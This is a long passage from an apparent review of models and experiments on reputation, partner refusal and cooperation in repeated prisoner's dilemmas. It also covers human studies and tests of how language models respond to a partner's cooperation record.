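Subtracting the lowest score from every agent's score strengthens selection. In the earlier example with equal numbers of both types and nobody refusing, cooperators scored 4,863 on average and defectors 8,511. If the number of children were proportional to raw scores, a cooperator would have 0.73 children on average and a defector 1.27. With the subtraction, cooperators would have none if all agents of a type scored the same.

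One very low score has the opposite effect. If 99 agents score between 2,000 and 2,300 and one scores −1,000, the best of the 99 expects only 10 percent more offspring than the worst. Such heavy losses become likely when a is large. Memory should therefore evolve in the same direction under other fitness formulas, but the limits of 10, 20 and 0.5 may change.

The refusal rule affects the results more directly. Under the payoff formula above, a game is worth more than no game only if the partner defects with a probability below (1−gp)/a. For an agent that always cooperates, with g = 0.2, this gives:

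| Threat factor a | Highest defection probability worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.08 |

Refusing partners at 50 percent defections is right for this agent only at a = 1.6. When a is lower, the agent turns away partners worth playing, and when a is higher, it accepts partners it loses points by playing. More memory does not help in the second case, because the agent would still accept those partners under this rule.

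In the first generation, the partners that an agent with full memory keeps accepting defect about one time in six on average. Even with these partners, an always-cooperating agent with g = 0.2 loses points once a exceeds 4.8. It would do better if they refused to play with it, which they would do if it defected often. A fixed rule may therefore push populations toward defection at high threat, where a stricter rule might still protect cooperators.

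With the standard payoffs, the rule is too strict, and an agent can be more lenient only by having less memory. At a threshold of 0.3, agents with ρ = 0.9 would wrongly refuse each other only 1 percent of the time. A mutant without memory would then gain about 1 percent instead of 25 percent. Memory would probably still shrink, but more slowly, because agents would still lose points by refusing real defectors.

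Population size may also matter, and Cetin and Bingol always used 100 agents. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), where players react to earlier rounds, populations of 100 players stayed at low payoffs in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and a high mutation rate, players who remembered two rounds reached the maximum payoff in almost all games.

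### How trustworthy and untrustworthy agents can coexist

In the 2016 model, populations tend toward one extreme or swing between the two. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) describes conditions under which very different cooperation probabilities persist side by side. It uses a two-player trust game. If player 1 does not trust player 2, both get s. If player 1 trusts player 2, player 2 cooperates with an inherited, fixed probability p. Cooperation gives both players r, while defection gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and player 1 nothing, where 0 < s < r < 1.

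Player 1's behavior is also inherited. Some individuals accept everyone, some reject everyone, and "samplers" pay a cost c to see n of player 2's past decisions. A sampler of type k accepts if at least k of these were cooperative, so its acceptance threshold can evolve, unlike the one in the 2016 model. The probability that it accepts a partner is

Σ C(n,x) pˣ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed over x from k to n,

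where C(n,x) is the number of ways to choose x of the n decisions. With n = 2, this is p² for k = 2 and 1−(1−p)² for k = 1.

Without samplers, the most common value of p was always 0, because individuals that accept everyone reward untrustworthy partners and those that reject everyone treat all partners alike. Samplers give trustworthy individuals an advantage, but sampling lowers the sampler's payoff, so it is worthwhile only if partners differ. When samplers saw one decision, p always clustered around a single value, which rose above 0 only when mutation kept p varied enough.

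When samplers saw two decisions, the population could split in two. Against someone who accepts everyone, player 2 does best with p = 0. Against a mixture of people who accept everyone and samplers, a fairly high p can do equally well. In one of their examples, s = 0.56 and r = 0.77, and most samplers required two cooperative decisions out of two. Leaving out the other samplers, player 2 earns

1 − 0.23p

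from someone who accepts everyone and

0.56 + p²(0.44 − 0.23p)

from a sampler. If there are about nine people who accept everyone for every ten samplers, p = 0 and p = 0.96 earn the same, and the values between them earn less. Selection therefore favors both ends, and the resulting differences between partners make sampling worth its cost.

With other payoffs and mutation rates, the mixture cycled. Trustworthy partners made it safe to accept everyone, which favored less trustworthy partners. Less trustworthy partners then favored rejecting everyone. In 100,000 random parameter combinations for each number of observed decisions, n, splits and unstable outcomes became more common as n rose from 2 to 4. According to *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, later work extended the argument to all games with two pure strategies, where some individuals always use one strategy, some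 always use the other, and some respond to what they learn about their opponent.

Samplers in this model can observe a partner without playing it, so they can keep gathering evidence after a bad first impression. In the 2016 model, a bad first impression cuts off further evidence, so memory lowers payoffs among cooperators even though it carries no direct payoff penalty.

Foster and Kokko (2006), in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, found the same dependence on variation when cooperation is between species. They modeled hosts, such as plants, that can favor the more helpful of the bacteria living on them. Once this choice had removed the unhelpful bacteria, it only lowered hosts' fitness, so it disappeared and cooperation collapsed. Adding bacteria from a varied outside population each generation prevented the collapse if there were enough of them. When outsiders made up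 1 in 100,000 of the bacteria, cooperation eventually collapsed. At 1 in 10,000 it rose and fell in cycles, and at 1 in 100 it was stable. Memory in the 2016 model likewise lost its value once skeptics had removed the defectors.

In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2008), individuals inherit a level of cooperation and the minimum level they demand from a partner. An individual leaves a partner that falls short, even though searching for a new one reduces its payoff. According to the University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy*, leaving is worthwhile only if better partners exist and enough time remains to benefit from one. When both conditions hold, choosiness and cooperation can rise together from an uncooperative start. How far they rise depends heavily on the amount of variation that mutation and similar processes maintain.

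Cooperation can last even when only some individuals are choosy about their partners. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports simulations in which individuals could inherit either a preference for partners with a good reputation or a willingness to accept a random partner. Both traits persisted, with choosy individuals making up about half of the population, and cooperation averaged 88 percent despite occasional invasions by defectors.

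## Facing partners who adapt to being rated

A fixed-probability agent's record is a good guide to its future moves. A partner that knows how others judge it can instead choose its moves to keep its perceived cooperation ratio just high enough for others to keep playing with it. The threat of refusal gives it a reason to cooperate, but no more often than it must to avoid being refused.

### Spending a good record

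Suppose an agent always cooperates and accepts any partner whose ratio is above 0.5. Its partner cooperates (C) twice and then alternates between defection (D) and cooperation:

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| Cooperations minus defections | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Raw ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
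| Rule of succession | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The partner's cooperations always outnumber its defections, so the ratio stays above 0.5 under either formula and the agent accepts the partner for as long as they meet. From the second game on, the partner alternately earns 3 and 5 points, an average of 4, while the agent earns 3 and 0, an average of 1.5. If both always cooperated, each would earn 3 per game.

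An agent with a fixed ρ of 0.5 would defect just as often in the long run, but it could not time its defections. Only about 7 percent of such agents would keep their ratio above 0.5 throughout 30 games. The alternating partner gains because it defects only when it has cooperated enough to stay acceptable afterwards. It could also cooperate 100 times, then defect 99 times in a row and still be acceptable.

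### Testing four stricter rules

The agent could raise its threshold, look only at recent games, cap the number of defections it accepts, or answer defections with defections of its own. The table compares these rules over 30 games. I calculated its figures from the standard payoffs; they are not simulation results. The second column covers the alternating partner, and the next two assume a partner that knows the rule and the number of games and maximizes its own payoff. The last column gives the chance that the agent refuses a fixed-probability partner with ρ = 0.9 before the 30 games end.

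| Agent's rule | Alternating partner earns | Best a partner can earn | Agent then earns | Refuses a partner with ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio above 0.5 | 118 | 120 | 45 | 20% |
| Ratio above 0.7, after two trial games | 11 | 108 | 63 | 39% |
| Ratio above 0.5 in the last three games | 19 | 110 | 60 | 47% |
| Refuse after the third defection | 27 | 96 | 81 | 57% |
| Refuse after the sixth defection | 51 | 102 | 72 | 6% |
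| Match the partner's total of defections | 76 | 92 | 87 | never |

Steady cooperation would earn the partner 90 points, which the alternating pattern no longer beats under any of the stricter rules. A partner that adjusts its pattern to the new rule can still earn more than 90. No rule can prevent two of those extra points, because nobody can respond to a defection in the last game.

Raising the threshold α reduces the partner's gain from defecting but does not remove it. In a long run, a partner can defect in a share 1−α of its games and earn 5 − 2α per game, while the agent earns 3α. At a threshold of 0.9, the partner earns 3.2 and the agent 2.7. At 0.3, the threshold that did best against unresponsive agents, the partner earns 4.4 and the agent 0.9. Only a threshold of 1 would remove the gain, and a partner that defected even once would fail it.

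Rating a partner only on recent games prevents it from defecting many times in a row after a long period of cooperation. With a window of three games, the partner's best pattern is C, C, D, repeated, which earns an average of 3.67 per game. A window of five games allows two defections in every five, and the allowed share approaches one half as the window grows. Windows of one or two games allow no defections, so a single slip ends the relationship. Discounting old games involves the same trade-off between limiting defection and tolerating slips.

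A cap limits the partner's total number of defections instead of the rate. Each defection against a cooperator gains the partner 2 points over cooperating, so a cap of K defections limits the total gain to 2K points, however many games they play. But a partner with ρ = 0.9 reaches the cap after 10K games on average, so the agent has to raise the cap if it expects a longer relationship. A cap that rises in proportion to the number of games is again a limit on the ratio of defections to games.

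Under the matching rule, the agent cooperates unless its partner has defected more often than it has. It answers the alternating partner's defection in game 3 by defecting in game 4, when the partner cooperates. From then on, the two take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points, less than the 3 available from steady cooperation. Against a partner with ρ = 0.9, the agent also ends up defecting in a tenth of its games, and both average 2.89. Matching does well in both tests, but it requires defecting in response to the partner, which a fixed-probability agent cannot do.

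Matching also works only between agents that keep meeting. If agents judge a partner by a shared record, the partner can choose whom to exploit. In a population of 100, a partner could always cooperate with 60 agents and defect against the other 39. Its pooled cooperation ratio would be 0.61, and any agent that relied on that ratio alone would accept it as a partner, including the 39 that lose every game against it.

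### What a few past moves can support

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) studies how far strangers can sustain cooperation by looking at one another's past moves. In its model, agents in a very large population meet a new partner every round. Before playing, each agent sees k moves that its partner made against others, drawn at random from the partner's whole past. Agents cannot refuse a game, so they can respond to a bad record only by defecting.

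Most agents do whatever earns them the most in the long run. A few are committed to fixed behavior, and the simplest of these cooperate with a fixed probability. These committed agents make records informative. If every agent chose moves purely for gain, a past defection might not help predict the next move. When some agents defect out of habit, an agent with more defections on record is more likely to defect again.

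The results depend on two numbers. One is how much a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the other is how much it gains by defecting against a defector, both measured relative to the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection:

g = (T−R)/(R−P) and l = (P−S)/(R−P).

The standard payoffs give g = 1 and l = 0.5.

Heller and Mohlin prove that when g is larger than l, every payoff-maximizing agent ends up defecting, however many past moves agents can see. Future partners see how often an agent defected but not against whom. With the standard payoffs, a defection gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so an agent willing to have a certain number of defections on its record should use them against partners with good records. Partners then defect more against agents with good records, so nobody has a reason to earn one, and an agent that always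 defects does better than the rest.

The proof assumes that agents respond only to the sample they see. If they can also use their own history and the date, full cooperation still cannot last, but Heller and Mohlin do not rule out partial cooperation.

When g is smaller than l, it is best to defect against partners that are likely to defect, and cooperation can survive if agents see at least two moves. Agents then cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some defect and some cooperate. The share that defects, q, has to be neither 0 nor 1:

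- If nobody responded to a single defection, an agent could defect occasionally at almost no cost, because future partners would rarely see two defections at once.
- If everybody did, each defection would reach k later partners on average and cause k new ones, so defection would spread through the population.

Heller and Mohlin work out an example with g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, in which the committed agents cooperate with probability 0.5. With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, these values of g and l require lowering S from 0 to −5. When an agent sees one defection in two moves, the chance that the partner is committed is one third, so the chance that the partner defects now is one sixth. Defecting against this partner gains 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6, or 4/3, in their units. On average, two future partners will see the defection and a share q of them will respond to it. The agent loses l + 1 = 4 from each response,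 so the total expected loss is 8q, which equals the gain when q is 1/6.

This rule depends on the number of defections and hardly at all on the cooperation ratio. If agents could see 20 moves, they would still defect against a partner that had defected in two of them, even though its ratio would be 0.9. Heller and Mohlin also give an example in which agents follow the ratio instead. Everyone sees three of a partner's moves and plays the more common one. Universal cooperation, universal defection and a population in which each move is equally likely to be cooperation or defection are all consistent with this second rule.

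Earlier theories showed how strangers could sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. In one of them, any agent whose partner defects then defects forever, so a single defection eventually ruins cooperation for everyone, including the agent that first defected. One agent that always defects, whatever the consequences, is enough to cause this collapse.

The range of games in which cooperation can survive depends on what agents see:

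| What an agent sees of its partner's past games (at least two) | Cooperation can survive if | With the standard payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's moves | g < l | no, 1 is above 0.5 |
| Only whether both players cooperated | g < (l+1)/2 | no, 1 is above 0.75 |
| Both players' moves | g < (l+1)/2 | no, 1 is above 0.75 |
| The partner's moves, but only in games where its opponent cooperated | always | yes |

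More information can make cooperation harder to sustain. If g lies between (l+1)/2 and l, cooperation can survive when agents see only the partner's moves, but not when they see both players' moves. The last kind of information also contains less than both players' moves, yet it can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. It hides what an agent did to a defector, so agents can punish defectors without damaging their own records. Refusing a game also lets them do this.

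With the standard payoffs, agents that adapt and cannot refuse to play cannot sustain cooperation if they know only a stranger's cooperation ratio. They would also need to know how the stranger's opponents behaved.

### Simple records with noise

Heller and Mohlin's main model has no recording errors. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) adds them to a model in which an agent's record is just the number of times it has defected. Each cooperation has a small chance of being recorded as a defection. Agents again meet strangers in every round, see only each other's records, and survive to the next round with a fixed probability. Newborns with clean records replace those that die.

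The strategy they study is a cap. Two agents cooperate if both have fewer than K recorded defections, and otherwise both defect. An agent that reaches K never gets its good record back. Three considerations limit the choice of K:

- K has to be large enough that errors alone do not soon push most agents over it.
- If K is too large, an agent with a clean record can defect safely for a long time.
- An agent one defection short of the cap has to be willing to defect against a partner with a bad record, although this costs the agent its own good record.

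Clark and colleagues show that when lives are long and errors rare, some K supports cooperation if

g < l/(1+l),

and that the share of agents with good records can then reach l/(1+l) but not exceed it. The ceiling comes from the agent that is one defection short of the cap. If cooperators are very common, a good record is so valuable that this agent would rather be exploited by a defector than lose it. It then stops punishing, and the threat behind the cap disappears. There is also a floor, because the share of agents with good records must exceed g. Otherwise, a good record is worth too little to stop a newborn from cheating a cooperator.

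The standard payoffs are far from meeting the condition, since l/(1+l) is 1/3 and g is 1. Lowering S alone cannot help, because l/(1+l) is always below 1, so the temptation T would also have to fall. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, one of the cases that Clark and colleagues use, up to 71 percent of agents can have good records. If R = 3 and P = 1, these values correspond to T = 4 and S = −4.

The choice of K can sharply change the share of agents who have good records in the long run. In an example with a survival probability of 0.8 and an error rate of 2 percent, Clark and colleagues found that this share was only 25 percent when a single recorded defection was enough to lose a good record. When it took two defections, the share settled at 99 percent if everyone started with a clean record and at 65 percent if everyone started with a bad one.

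The result extends to rules based on a ratio. Clark and colleagues consider every rule that divides records into good and bad and never lets a bad record recover. These include rules under which a record turns bad once the fraction of defections crosses a threshold. None of them does better than the best cap when lives are long and errors are rare. The refusal rule with unlimited memory is similar because its refusals are permanent.

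The same researchers treat richer records in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020). If updates to an agent's record can depend on both players' moves, the population can sustain any behavior that gives everyone more than the worst payoff others could force on them. Records that depend only on the agent's own moves can sustain fewer kinds of behavior.

### Counting a partner's recent cooperations

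Two agents that keep meeting can respond to each other directly, so they need not rely on strangers' reactions. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) ask which strategies based on the other player's last n moves make full cooperation the best reply. They assume the game goes on forever and players care about their average payoff.

Their most general result concerns counting strategies, which respond to how often the other player cooperated in the last n rounds and ignore the order. In the donation game, with benefit b and cost c, let k be the number of defections in the last n moves. A counting strategy makes steady cooperation the best reply if and only if it always cooperates after n cooperations and, after k defections, cooperates with a probability of at most

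1 − (k/n)(c/b).

Each remembered defection must therefore lower the chance of cooperation by at least c/(nb). If b is twice c and n is 4, the upper limits are as follows:

| Defections in the last four moves | Highest chance of cooperating | Chance under a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column describes an agent that cooperates if more than half of the last four moves were cooperative. It is much harsher than necessary after two or more defections, but it breaks the condition by still cooperating after the first. The other player can repeat C, C, C, D, receiving b in every round and losing c in only three rounds out of four. A threshold of 0.5 has the same flaw with any window of three or more rounds, because the agent still cooperates when the window contains one defection.

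The proof uses the fact that, against a player who looks only at the other's last n moves, some best reply is deterministic and depends only on one's own last n moves. Any such reply eventually repeats a fixed sequence, so the condition can be checked by comparing the payoff from steady cooperation with the payoffs from a limited number of sequences. For n = 2 there are six: C, D, CD, CCD, CDD and CCDD.

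This method also works for the standard payoffs, although the general prisoner's dilemma has more conditions than the donation game. An agent passes all six tests if it cooperates with probability 0.64 after one defection in the last two games and 0.5 after two. Against this agent, a player who always defects earns 3 points per game, the same as one who always cooperates, and every other sequence that includes a defection earns less. The alternating partner averages 2.74 instead of 4.

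Such an agent is also lenient toward a partner that defects only occasionally. Against a fixed-probability partner with ρ = 0.9, it cooperates in 93 percent of games and averages 2.83 points, while the partner averages 2.98. A graded response can penalize every defection without ending the relationship, whereas a threshold rule either leaves a defection unpunished or ends the relationship.

A counting strategy needs more memory than tracking a ratio does, even though it ignores the order of moves. To update its count, the agent has to know which move is about to drop out of the window, so it must store the whole sequence of moves in the window. It also needs to randomize its own moves, and the right probabilities depend on the payoffs.

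Glynatsi and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who copied more successful strategies and occasionally tried random new ones. Cooperation was high only when strategies that met the researchers' conditions evolved. Longer memory helped much less when players could respond only to the number of defections than when they could also respond to their order. When players could respond to order, the strategies that evolved punished a defection in the last round more than one from two rounds ago, although the conditions treat the two alike. The researchers explain that evolved strategies are never perfectly cooperative, and that those that punish at once resist invaders better.

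### Keeping the two totals close

A cooperation ratio also leaves out the agent's own conduct. A partner that has defected in half of its games may be exploiting the agent, or it may be retaliating against the agent's defections. *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies a strategy that distinguishes these cases. A cumulative reciprocator subtracts its own number of defections from the other player's and cooperates as long as the difference is at most Δ, its tolerance. The matching rule in the earlier test is this strategy with Δ = 0.

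The strategy prevents exploitation because two players' payoffs differ only through games in which one defects and the other cooperates. With the standard payoffs, the gap between their totals is always 5 times the difference in their numbers of defections. Without errors, the reciprocator cooperates until the other player's defections outnumber its own by more than Δ, and then defects until the difference falls back to Δ. The other player can therefore never be ahead by more than 5(Δ+1) points, and the average lead per game approaches zero as more games are played. Li and colleagues prove that the two average payoffs are equal in the long run against any opponent and at any error rate.

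When there are no errors, steady cooperation is a best reply to a cumulative reciprocator. If another strategy earned more than 3 points per game against the reciprocator, the reciprocator would also earn more than 3, but the two players cannot both average more than 3.

Tit-for-Tat also guarantees equal payoffs, but one mistake can set off a long series of retaliations. Tolerance prevents this. If two cumulative reciprocators with Δ = 1 each make the wrong move 1 percent of the time, the formula of Li and colleagues gives a cooperation rate of 98.7 percent. If they make the wrong move 10 percent of the time, the rate is 87 percent, close to the maximum of 90 percent.

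*Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) calls a strategy a "friendly rival" if it cooperates fully with copies of itself despite rare errors and never lets the other player earn more. Such strategies are scarce when players remember a fixed number of rounds. None exists with one round of memory, and with three rounds fewer than one in a million deterministic strategies qualify. A cumulative reciprocator with some tolerance has both properties and needs to store only one running number.

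Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Li and colleagues found that when it plays against a cumulative reciprocator, errors make all four outcomes equally common. Both players then average only 2.25 points, although each strategy cooperates with copies of itself. With errors, an unconditional cooperator also scores slightly more against a cumulative reciprocator than a second cumulative reciprocator would, so cumulative reciprocity is not fully stable.

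To see whether the strategy could spread, Li and colleagues introduced it at a frequency of 0.1 percent into nine populations, each using one other strategy. It took over six of them, including populations of defectors and of Tit-for-Tat players. One of the six used HardMajority, which *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) defines as defecting first and continuing to defect unless the opponent has cooperated more often than defected. This is the 0.5 threshold applied to an agent's own moves. Two HardMajority players defect forever unless an error occurs, but the alternating partner has to cooperate only once to start exploiting either of them.

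Cumulative reciprocity did not take over populations that already cooperated almost unconditionally. It spread against win-stay, lose-shift only if at least 37 to 49 percent of the population already used it, depending on the error rate.

It did best where cooperation was hard to achieve. Li and colleagues let it compete with 14,641 strategies that remember one round, at an error rate of 1 percent. With the standard payoffs, it became the most common strategy. When they raised R, the reward for mutual cooperation, above about 3.6, strategies similar to generous Tit-for-Tat took over. At about 3.7 and above, win-stay, lose-shift took over.

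*Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different summary of the whole history. An agent counts how often the two players made the same move and cooperates once this index passes a threshold. The alternating partner would score badly against an agent that always cooperates, since their moves differ in half of the games. But mutual defection raises the index as much as mutual cooperation does, so the index reflects how well the two players coordinate rather than how cooperative the partner is. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) gives agents a model of the other player's mind. Its "Bayesian Reciprocator" did better in evolutionary competition than existing strategies that follow fixed rules, and it sustained cooperation over a wider range of games and error rates.

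Li and colleagues also tested cumulative reciprocity on people. They recruited 172 participants online, who played at least 20 rounds with the same partner for the standard payoffs, converted into pence. In one version of the game, the computer reversed 10 percent of their decisions. Participants cooperated in 73 percent of decisions in the version without errors and 63 percent in the version with them.

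The researchers then compared each person's moves with the predictions of eight strategies, including Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger and cumulative reciprocity with Δ = 3. Without errors, all eight fitted equally well, because cooperative strategies behave alike when nobody defects. With errors, only cumulative reciprocity correctly predicted all 20 decisions of a substantial share of participants. In every round, the screen showed how often each player had cooperated so far, which probably made comparing totals easier than it is in everyday life.

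## How people and language models respond to a cooperation ratio

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the screen showed how often each player had cooperated so far. A simulated agent plays with partners whose cooperation ratio is above its threshold and refuses the rest. Other experiments have varied what people see of a partner's past, which can help show whether people also use a threshold, respond gradually to the ratio, or look mostly at the last move. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models.

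### People choosing whom to play

The closest human counterpart to the refusal models comes from Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*. They put 243 people in groups of 17 to 25 and linked each person to four others. In each of 25 rounds, participants chose one move for all their neighbors. They earned 7 points per cooperating neighbor if they cooperated and 10 if they defected, and nothing from defecting neighbors. They could then cut links, propose up to five new ones, and accept or reject proposals from others. Participants saw the last 0, 1, 3 or 5 moves of everyone in the group.

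| Past moves displayed | Cooperative moves | Share of possible links in place at the end | Links broken per player and round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 85% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 49% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 58% | 61% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 59% | 61% | 0.8 |

Without any record, players knew how many of their neighbors had defected but not which ones, and cooperation fell from about 50 to 20 percent over the session. Displaying one move doubled average cooperation, and five moves produced no more than three. The effect of displaying three moves instead of one is less certain, because one group played with 0 and 1 displayed moves and a different group with 3 and 5.

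Participants turned some people down, even though a link to a defector did not lower their payoff and a selfish player should have accepted everybody. Refusing gave them no immediate gain, but it put pressure on defectors. Cooperators in the Bogazici models are in nearly the same position, since they lose nothing by playing a pure defector. In the evolutionary simulations of Cetin and Bingol, this kind of refusal disappeared under the standard payoffs.

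Two features of a record predicted how often others accepted a person's proposal: the share of cooperative moves and the last move. Cuesta and colleagues combine them into one score,

r = w × (last move) + (1−w) × (share of cooperative moves),

where the last move counts as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. The best fit was w = 0.28 with three displayed moves and w = 0.165 with five. (One passage of the paper gives w the opposite meaning, but its worked example fits this one.)

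The last move also counts toward the share of cooperative moves, so its total weight is larger than w. With five displayed moves, its weight is 0.165 + 0.835/5, or 0.33, and each earlier move has a weight of 0.17. With three moves, the weights are 0.52 and 0.24. In both cases the last move matters about twice as much as any other. Someone who cooperated in three of five rounds but defected in the last therefore did about as well as someone who cooperated in two, including the last.

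Against a partner with a fixed ρ, the last move contains no more information than the others, so giving it double weight makes the estimate noisier. The loss of accuracy is small, since an agent that weighted five moves this way would be as accurate as one that weighted about 4.5 moves equally. If partners sometimes change, the agent gives up only a little accuracy to notice the change sooner.

The share of accepted proposals rose steadily with r, but Cuesta and colleagues pooled the decisions of many people, so the rise doesn't show that each person responded gradually. The pooled share would rise just as smoothly if everybody applied a strict threshold and the thresholds varied from person to person. The data do rule out a single threshold shared by everybody.

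Researchers disagree about whether cooperation requires a record of past moves. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson reported that cooperation could arise in a changing network without knowledge of reputations. *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018) replies that their participants saw other players' last actions when they chose moves and managed links, and that this already amounts to reputation. This objection is consistent with the table above, where displaying one move accounts for most of the increase in cooperation.

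Records do not help in every setting, however. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* reports no such benefit in an experiment that tested a model by Raub and Weesie. Records can also be wrong, as in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, which used the payoffs of Cuesta and colleagues in seven groups of 20 people with unreliable reputations. According to its title, cooperation survived and cheating was profitable.

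### People choosing a move

When people cannot refuse a partner, they can respond to the partner's record only through their own move. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 368 students in groups of eight. The students played at least 150 rounds, each with a random, anonymous member of their group, so any two met about 21 times. Before each game, the screen showed both players' moves in their last L games with each other, where L was between 0 and 4 and stayed the same for the whole session. Each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator 0.

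Cooperation started near 50 percent in every condition. Without a record of past games it fell to about 10 percent, and with any record it eventually recovered to more than 50 percent. Over the last 70 rounds, cooperation was highest, at about 60 percent, when players saw two past games.

The title of Ma and colleagues' paper is based on the peak in cooperation when players saw a record of two games. Cooperation was significantly higher then than with no record or with four games, but not significantly higher than with one or three. Cuesta and colleagues saw no decline between three and five displayed moves, though their records covered a player's conduct toward everyone, not toward one partner. Ma and colleagues also suggest that human working memory may have stayed small because a short memory helped people cooperate, but the difference between showing two games and showing four is weak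 evidence for that.

Their explanation of the peak is more plausible. A longer record of mutual cooperation made players less likely to defect without provocation, but it also kept old defections in view, and players reacted more strongly to a defection than to a cooperation. Ma and colleagues describe the combined effect with a formula. After n cooperations in the last L games, a player cooperates with probability

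(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L), with α = 0.097 and σ = 0.30.

Their payoffs are those of a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, plus a constant, so the formula can be compared with the limits that Glynatsi and colleagues derived for that game. For a record of four games:

| Defections in the last four games | Cooperation under the formula fitted to people | Highest level that still makes steady cooperation the best reply |
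|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The fitted response is very close to the limit, and slightly too forgiving after one or two defections. A partner that defects in every fourth game would average 2.02 points against it, compared with 1.98 for a steady cooperator, so occasional defection would make little difference to a partner's score. This close match may not hold for individual choices, because Ma and colleagues chose α and σ to reproduce average cooperation in whole sessions.

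In the formula, cooperation varies gradually with the partner's cooperation ratio, but the same paper also classifies people by a threshold. It labels a player a conditional cooperator if most of their choices fit the rule "cooperate if the partner's cooperation ratio is above 0.5", and 70 to 80 percent of the students qualified. This is only limited evidence for 0.5 in particular, because any threshold between 0 and 1 would have fitted the sessions with one or two displayed games equally well. With one game, the ratio can only be 0 or 1. With two it can also be 0.5, but the classification accepts either move at a tie. Only the sessions with three or four displayed games allow a comparison of thresholds. Even in those, most pairs settled into records of pure cooperation or pure defection, for which almost any conditional rule prescribes the same move.

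The two experiments suggest a graded response to the ratio, with extra weight on defections and recent moves. Neither provides good evidence for a shared threshold of 0.5. A modeler who wants agents to resemble these participants could replace the refusal rule with a probability of accepting that rises with the ratio. Such an agent would sometimes play a partner with a poor record, so it would keep collecting evidence about partners that an agent with a strict threshold would refuse.

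### People as the source of the record

In both experiments, the computer supplied the record for free and without errors. Nesterov (2023), in *Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation*, studied what happens when players have to create the record themselves. Participants played an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with randomly changing partners and could report what a partner had done.

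When reporting was free, most participants did it, and the groups cooperated. Few participants reported when it cost money, and their reports did not support cooperation if only the partner's next opponent saw them. If the reports went into a permanent public record, groups could still build up cooperation because the few reports accumulated. The simulated agents of Cinar and Bingol always answer a question about a stranger and lose no payoff by answering, so their results should be compared with the free-reporting case.

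A later set of sessions let participants pay to leave a star rating or a written review instead of an objective report. Both raised cooperation above the baseline, and reviews raised it significantly more than ratings alone. Reviews evidently gave readers something that ratings did not, although a subjective rating is vaguer than a cooperation ratio.

### Early language models against a fixed probability

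In *Nicer than Humans* (2025), Nicoló Fontana, Francesco Pierri and Luca Maria Aiello ran the most direct test of how a language model responds to a fixed-probability agent. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which date from 2022 to 2024, each played 100-round games against opponents that defected at random, with a probability that varied from game to game.

GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 all tended not to defect first, and they favored cooperation only when the opponent rarely defected. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 cooperated more than people typically do and were especially forgiving of opponents that defected in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated.

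Forgiveness earns nothing against an opponent that cooperates with a fixed probability, so Llama 3 came closest to the payoff-maximizing reply. The same behavior would do badly against a partner that retaliates. A player cannot know at the start which kind of partner it has, so the test measures a model's default attitude more than its skill.

### Strangers with a public score

Newer studies tell the model its partner's reputation before the two have played. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Two were instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, and three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first. In each trial, a model played a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger, with the standard payoffs. The prompt contained the stranger's recent moves and a score from −5 to 5, equal to cooperations minus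 defections, so a stranger that had cooperated in four of five games had a score of 3.

Jung and colleagues measured how much more often models cooperated with strangers scored 3 or higher than with those scored −3 or lower. The difference was 0.53 for the reasoning models and 0.37 for the instruction-tuned ones. Cooperation generally rose with the score in both groups, but it rose more steeply between negative and positive scores for the reasoning models.

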